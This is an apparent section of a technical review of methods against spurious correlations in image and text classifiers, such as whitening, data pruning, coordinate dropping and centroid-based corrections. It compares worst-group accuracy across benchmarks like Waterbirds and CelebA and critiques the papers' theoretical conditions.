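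Holstege and colleagues reply to Wadia and colleagues that the information that whitening removes favours simple features, so removing it can help when a spurious correlation changes. The two findings are compatible because Wadia and colleagues measured accuracy on data like the training data, where a strong feature that predicts the label is useful whether or not it is spurious. They also mostly whitened the inputs before the network had learned any features, whereas Holstege and colleagues whitened the representations of a pretrained, fine-tuned network.

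Holstege and colleagues' method assumes that the features with large eigenvalues are the spurious ones. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail, citing MultiNLI and the results of Dragutinović and colleagues as possible cases. One cannot tell from the spectrum whether the assumption is correct.

Partial whitening may be a reasonable compromise. Wadia and colleagues tested second-order optimisation, which adjusts each step for the curvature of the loss and can have the same effect as whitening. Pure second-order optimisation harmed generalisation. A regularised version, which equalised only the strongest directions and left the weak ones roughly unchanged, trained faster than gradient descent and at some settings also reached a lower test loss.

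### Training for equal eigenvalues

Whitening a finished representation cannot recover a core attribute that the network has lost. *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) therefore equalises the spectrum during training. It adds a term to the self-supervised objective that pushes the eigenvalues of the representations' covariance matrix towards the same value. The method needs no labels for either the task or the spurious attribute.

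An earlier version of the work, *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* by Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues, gives theoretical and experimental evidence that spurious features dominate the strongest directions early in training and lead to low-rank representations. This agrees with Park and colleagues' account of the link between spurious features and low rank, and adds an account of how the spectrum changes during training. Flattening the spectrum made networks trained with SimCLR and SimSiam more robust to spurious correlations and improved their performance on new tasks.

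Park and colleagues had less success when they trained the components of a representation to be less correlated, since the network did not become less biased. Their penalty is not quite the same as one that equalises variances, because uncorrelated components can still have very different variances, and the strongest ones then keep their advantage in a later classifier. Comparing both penalties on the same data, with linear probes for the core attribute, would show whether equal variances explain the difference in results, and whether the network learns more about the core attribute or only encodes it more strongly.

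## Removing samples or features

Whitening keeps every direction of a representation and changes only its strength. A more drastic option is to delete part of the data or part of the representation, depending on where researchers think the spurious correlation is.

- **Deleting samples** assumes that particular training samples teach the network the correlation, and that the remaining ones are enough to learn the core attribute.
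- **Reweighting samples**, as JTT and DeFund do with an error set, assumes that the samples are all useful but occur in the wrong proportions.
- **Deleting features** assumes that the network has learned both attributes and encodes them separately enough to remove one and keep the other.

Deleting samples and reweighting them can produce the same balance. Only 240 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are bias-conflicting, so balancing the dataset by randomly deleting bias-aligned images would leave 480 images. Giving each bias-conflicting image 19 times the weight of a bias-aligned one keeps all the images, but the network may then memorise the bias-conflicting ones.

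Samples can also be dropped temporarily. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) drops samples from training once the network has learned them, which forces it to learn the next easiest attribute. In the paper's example, a classifier of cows and camels learns the background first, then the lighting, and finally the animals. The order in which samples drop out ranks them by how strongly they show spurious attributes, and this ranking guides the training of the final model.

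### Pruning samples with hard core attributes

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, start from a case that reweighting handles badly. They trained networks on CelebA to tell men from women, using a training set in which 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses, so there were no women with glasses to give extra weight to. Adding a few men with glasses significantly reduced test accuracy on women with glasses. Methods that look for easily learned samples also failed to pick out the images with glasses, even when half of the men wore them.

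To find out which samples cause a network to learn the correlation, they trained a small network on ordinary CIFAR-10 and measured each image's error early in training, ‖p − y‖, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A large error means the core attribute is hard to learn from that image. They drew a line through 100 images of one class and trained a new network. At test time, they drew the same line on images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

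The network hardly used the line when it was on the 100 easiest images, but relied on it heavily when it was on the 100 hardest. In further experiments, reliance grew more than proportionally with the difficulty of the images.

One simple explanation is gradient starvation. Suppose the core attribute gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for an easy image but only 0.5 for a hard one. The gradients at the output are then 0.01 and 0.5, so 100 hard images push the network towards using the line as strongly as 5,000 easy ones.

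The pruning method follows from this result.

1. Train a network briefly and score every sample by its error.
2. Remove a small subset with the highest scores, which includes the samples that combine the spurious attribute with a hard core attribute.
3. Train a new network on the rest.

When the spurious signal is weak, Mulchandani and Kim's method doesn't require knowing which samples contain it, because the score mostly reflects the core attribute. Their university reports that removing the samples has no significant adverse effects (NC State, 2025). Mulchandani and Kim also report better results than earlier methods on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, where the spurious signal is strong.

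When the spurious signal is strong, as in Waterbirds, the hardest images include the bias-conflicting ones, which should be kept. Pruning must then be limited to samples that have the spurious attribute. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* says the pruning experiments rely on group labels, which probably refers to this setting.

*Better than Balancing* uses data attribution to find and remove the training samples that contribute most to the bias. Data attribution estimates how much each training sample affects a model's predictions.

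### When the spurious attribute dominates the score

Most pruning methods aim to save computation, and they can make bias worse. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing ones can produce highly biased classifiers. The memorisation-guided paper explains why with a model of very wide networks, in which a fixed kernel K(x, x′) describes how much a training step on sample x′ changes the output for sample x. Let y be the label and a the spurious attribute, each +1 or −1. The model assumes that

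K(x, x′) = β_c yy′ + β_s aa′,

so each attribute contributes a matrix of rank one. The start of training then follows in four steps.

1. Before training, the average output is zero. The loss gradient therefore has an average size of ½ for every sample.
2. A small step changes the output for x in proportion to the average of K(x, xᵢ)yᵢ over the training samples.
3. The average of yᵢyᵢ is 1, and the average of aᵢyᵢ is 2b − 1, where b is the bias ratio.
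4. The margin (output times label) therefore grows in proportion to β_c + (2b − 1)β_s for bias-aligned samples, and to β_c − (2b − 1)β_s for bias-conflicting ones.

In this model, if (2b − 1)β_s > β_c, the network at first gets worse on bias-conflicting samples, however clear their core attribute is. A score based on early loss then mainly separates bias-conflicting from bias-aligned samples and is a poor measure of how difficult the core attribute is.

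In the theorem, β is a coefficient of the kernel, but the paper's check uses a linear model with inputs (β_c y, β_s a), where β is the strength of a feature. The kernel of a linear model is the dot product of two inputs, which squares the strengths, so the condition should be (2b − 1)β_s² > β_c².

With a bias ratio of 80%, a core strength of 1 and a spurious strength of 1.5, the spurious attribute dominates after one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1. The step gives the core feature a weight of 0.5 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.45. These weights contribute 0.5 and 0.675 to the output when multiplied by the feature strengths, so the margin is 1.175 for bias-aligned samples and −0.175 for bias-conflicting ones. The squared condition correctly predicts this, since 0.6 × 1.5² = 1.35 is greater than 1, but the unsquared condition predicts that the core attribute dominates,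 since 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 is less than 1.

The paper reports that its simulations change behaviour at the threshold given by the unsquared condition. The two conditions are hard to tell apart at high bias ratios. For example, at a ratio of 95%, the spurious feature must be 1.11 times as strong as the core feature under the unsquared condition and 1.05 times as strong under the squared one.

### Scoring the two attributes separately

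The paper's remedy is to measure the difficulty of each attribute with its own network.

1. **Train a biased network** for a tenth of the usual number of epochs. After each epoch, give more weight to the samples with the lowest loss.
2. **Train a second network** with the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities added to its outputs. As in DeNetDM's first stage, this pushes the second network towards the core attribute.
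3. **Average each sample's loss** over the epochs, separately for the two networks. This average stands in for a measure of how much a network must memorise the sample.
4. **Select the samples to keep.** Cluster the samples by their losses under the biased network, and draw first from the high-loss cluster, which should contain the bias-conflicting samples. Fill any remaining places from the low-loss cluster.

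When the selection keeps at least 40% of the data, it fills those places with samples whose core attribute is easy, in line with Mulchandani and Kim's finding. When it keeps less, it samples evenly across difficulty levels to preserve variety, except on Colored MNIST, where it always takes the easy samples.

The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 10% of each dataset. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and UrbanCars-B contains images of city and country cars on city or country backgrounds. The Colored MNIST data have a bias ratio of 99.5%.

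| Samples kept | Waterbirds (%) | Colored MNIST (%) | MetaShift (%) | UrbanCars-B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| Lowest early error | 39.9 | 0.0 | 53.5 | 35.6 |
| Highest early error | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| Bias-conflicting first, using group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| Memorisation-guided selection | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

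Keeping only the easiest samples fails badly on Colored MNIST because it discards rare but valid ones. Keeping only the hardest samples works on Waterbirds but not on MetaShift or UrbanCars-B. Memorisation-guided selection matches or beats selection with group labels on three datasets, which suggests that the choice of bias-aligned samples also matters.

Selecting 10% of the images happens to suit two of the datasets. Bias-conflicting images make up 5% of Waterbirds and of UrbanCars-B, so perfect clustering would select equal numbers of bias-conflicting and bias-aligned images. In MetaShift, bias-conflicting images make up more than 10%, so perfect clustering would select only those and reverse the correlation. The small selection saves no computation in the final training, because the researchers trained on it for ten times as many epochs. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell from 98.0%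 to 92.8%.

### Projecting out directions

Morwani and colleagues remove features rather than samples, building on their finding that a small network trained on frozen ResNet-50 features depends on only a few input directions. Their method, OrthoP, trains one such network, takes the strongest directions of its first-layer weights, and removes those directions from every input. It then trains a second network on what remains and averages the two networks' outputs to make the final prediction.

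For the data in their earlier theorem, they prove that the second network uses only the coordinates that the first one ignores. On real data the separation is less complete. When two networks were trained independently on Waterbirds, the one that made more mistakes also made 97% of the other's mistakes. With OrthoP, this overlap was still 85%. On the two-class version of Imagenette, OrthoP reduced the overlap from 96% to 79%.

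Averaging the two networks made predictions more robust to random noise added to the features. But Morwani and colleagues' main experiments do not measure worst-group accuracy, and noise is a different problem from a spurious correlation. Averaging also keeps the first network's predictions, including any that depend on the background.

The removed directions can also carry the core attribute, and removing them can then leave a completely biased second model. In the example with strengths of 1 and 1.5, the first gradient step produces a model that uses a single direction, with weights of 0.5 and 0.45. Removing this direction leaves only the perpendicular one, along which an input's value is proportional to 0.45y − 0.75a. This equals −0.3y for bias-aligned samples and 1.2y for bias-conflicting ones. The most accurate linear classifier using this value classifies every bias-aligned sample correctly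 and every bias-conflicting one incorrectly.

### Dropping coordinates tied to errors

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, delete single coordinates of the representation and use the model's mistakes to choose them. For each class and each coordinate, they compute

δ = median activation on misclassified samples − median activation on correctly classified ones.

If a coordinate has a median activation of 2.0 on misclassified waterbirds and 0.5 on correctly classified ones, the difference δ is 1.5. High activation is then associated with mistakes, as it might be if the coordinate responds to land backgrounds. NeuronTune sets coordinates with positive δ to zero and fits a new last layer. It requires class labels but no group labels.

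Zheng and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the spurious attribute is much less noisy than the core one. They prove that their procedure brings the model closer to an unbiased one by moving the weight on the core part towards its correct value. The total weight on the spurious part does not change, so reliance on the spurious attribute falls only relative to reliance on the core one.

The proof also assumes that each coordinate responds about equally to the two attributes. Under this assumption, a coordinate that NeuronTune discards carries about as much of the core attribute as of the spurious one. The method can still work if other coordinates also carry the core attribute, but not if the discarded ones are its only source. Which coordinates are discarded also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating a representation preserves its information and effective rank, but can spread an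 attribute from one coordinate across all of them.

### Using clusters to find and correct the bias

In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for bias in where samples lie relative to each class's centroid (its average representation). Their method, NSF (Neutralizing Spurious Features), has four steps.

1. Split each class into samples that are closer to their own centroid and samples that are closer to another class's centroid.
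2. Average the means of the two subsets, giving each the same weight.
3. Learn one scale and one shift per coordinate, shared by all classes, that bring every sample close to this neutral mean for its class.
4. Fit a new classifier on the transformed representations, drawing equally from samples that were near their own centroid from the start and samples that the transformation moved back to it.

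The example with strengths of 1 and 1.5 shows how the first two steps work. Each sample is a pair (core, spurious), so a bias-conflicting sample of the positive class is (1, −1.5). At a bias ratio of 80%, the class centroids are (1, 0.9) and (−1, −0.9). The sample's squared distance is 5.76 to its own centroid and 4.36 to the other, so the split correctly identifies it as bias-conflicting. The two subsets of the positive class have means of (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), which average to (1, 0), canceling the spurious attribute and keeping the core one.

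Li and colleagues prove that the split is exact when 1 − (2b − 1)²B⁴ < 0, where B is the strength of the spurious attribute relative to the core. This is the same as (2b − 1)B² > 1, the corrected condition from the memorisation-guided model. The conditions match because the first gradient step of a linear model classifies these samples exactly as the nearest centroid does. With a spurious strength of 1.2 instead of 1.5, (2b − 1)B² is 0.86, so every sample is closest to its own centroid and the method has nothing to correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work for weaker biases, which data pruning addresses.

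On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% with ERM, 87.9% with the transformation alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone, and 91.4% with both. The split matters, since learning the transformation from random subsets gave only 74.0%.

The evidence from CelebA is less clear. Li and colleagues' activation maps show attention moving from the hair to the face after the correction, and they present this shift as removing a bias. But hair colour is the label in their main CelebA task, so if the maps come from that task, the correction shifted attention away from the core attribute.

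### Combining several representations

CHORD, the refitting method mentioned earlier, comes from largely the same group as NSF. Because a single representation may give a poor split, CHORD also splits the classes in the representations of other pretrained networks and in a partly whitened version of the original. It then tests each split in the original representation by learning a transformation that brings the two subsets together, and keeps only the samples that this transformation moves from the wrong centroid to the right one. Samples supported by more splits tend to get more weight when the new classifier is fitted.

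On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with the original representation alone, 86.8% when the selected samples from all representations counted equally, and 89.1% with the full weighting. Replacing the splits from the other networks with random ones lowered worst-group accuracy to 75.3%. On MultiNLI, adding the whitened version to the original and pretrained representations raised it from 74.2% to 75.3%.

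On recordings of emotional speech, a single CHORD model raised worst-group accuracy whether the groups were based on sex, race, either of two age divisions, or sex and race combined. Average worst-group accuracy across these five groupings rose from 59.6% to 67.0%. A method that targets one named attribute would not necessarily improve all five.

NSF and CHORD both fit their corrections on validation data without using its group labels. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water. This makes 2b − 1 zero, so the condition for NSF's split cannot hold on that set, and the theorem does not explain the method's success there. Hill and colleagues found that balanced data also help any refitted classifier, so part of the gain may come from the validation set.

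### Labels, accuracy and ways to fail

The table compares worst-group accuracy with two methods that use group labels. A dash marks a result missing from these comparisons.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Chest X-rays (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation-guided selection | None | 91.9 | – | – | – |
| NSF | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 70.2 |
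| CHORD | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 71.4 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | – |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 74.5 |

Group DRO still outperforms CHORD on MultiNLI and the chest X-rays, but not on Waterbirds or CelebA. Differences of a point or two between papers mean little. The ERM baseline for Waterbirds is 81.2% in the memorisation-guided paper, which balances the classes, and 72.6% in the other two. The memorisation-guided paper also takes its training settings from earlier studies, some of which may have used group labels to choose them.

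OrthoP is the only one of these methods built on low rank, and it uses the rank of a network's weights rather than its representations. CHORD's whitened version changes the spectrum but does not measure rank. In the memorisation-guided model, the rank-one terms for the two attributes differ only in strength, so rank does not favour either attribute. The model's selection method relies on simplicity bias instead, because the biased network must learn the spurious attribute first. Data pruning also treats spurious attributes as simple. NSF explicitly rejects that assumption, because the label can be a simple attribute such as colour. It assumes only that the spurious attribute is strong. NeuronTune uses neither rank nor simplicity to choose coordinates, although in its theory the spurious attribute is the less noisy one.

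Methods that delete samples can discard the only examples of an unusual but valid case. A waterbird on land, a mislabeled landbird and a waterbird that is hard to see can all have a high loss, so a high loss does not distinguish them. But these methods train a new network, which can learn a core attribute that the old one had lost. NeuronTune, NSF and CHORD keep the old representation, so they cannot restore a lost attribute, and they can damage a core attribute that shares its coordinates with the background. Fitting linear probes for the core attribute on balanced data before and after the deletion would reveal such damage, but this requires some samples with group labels.
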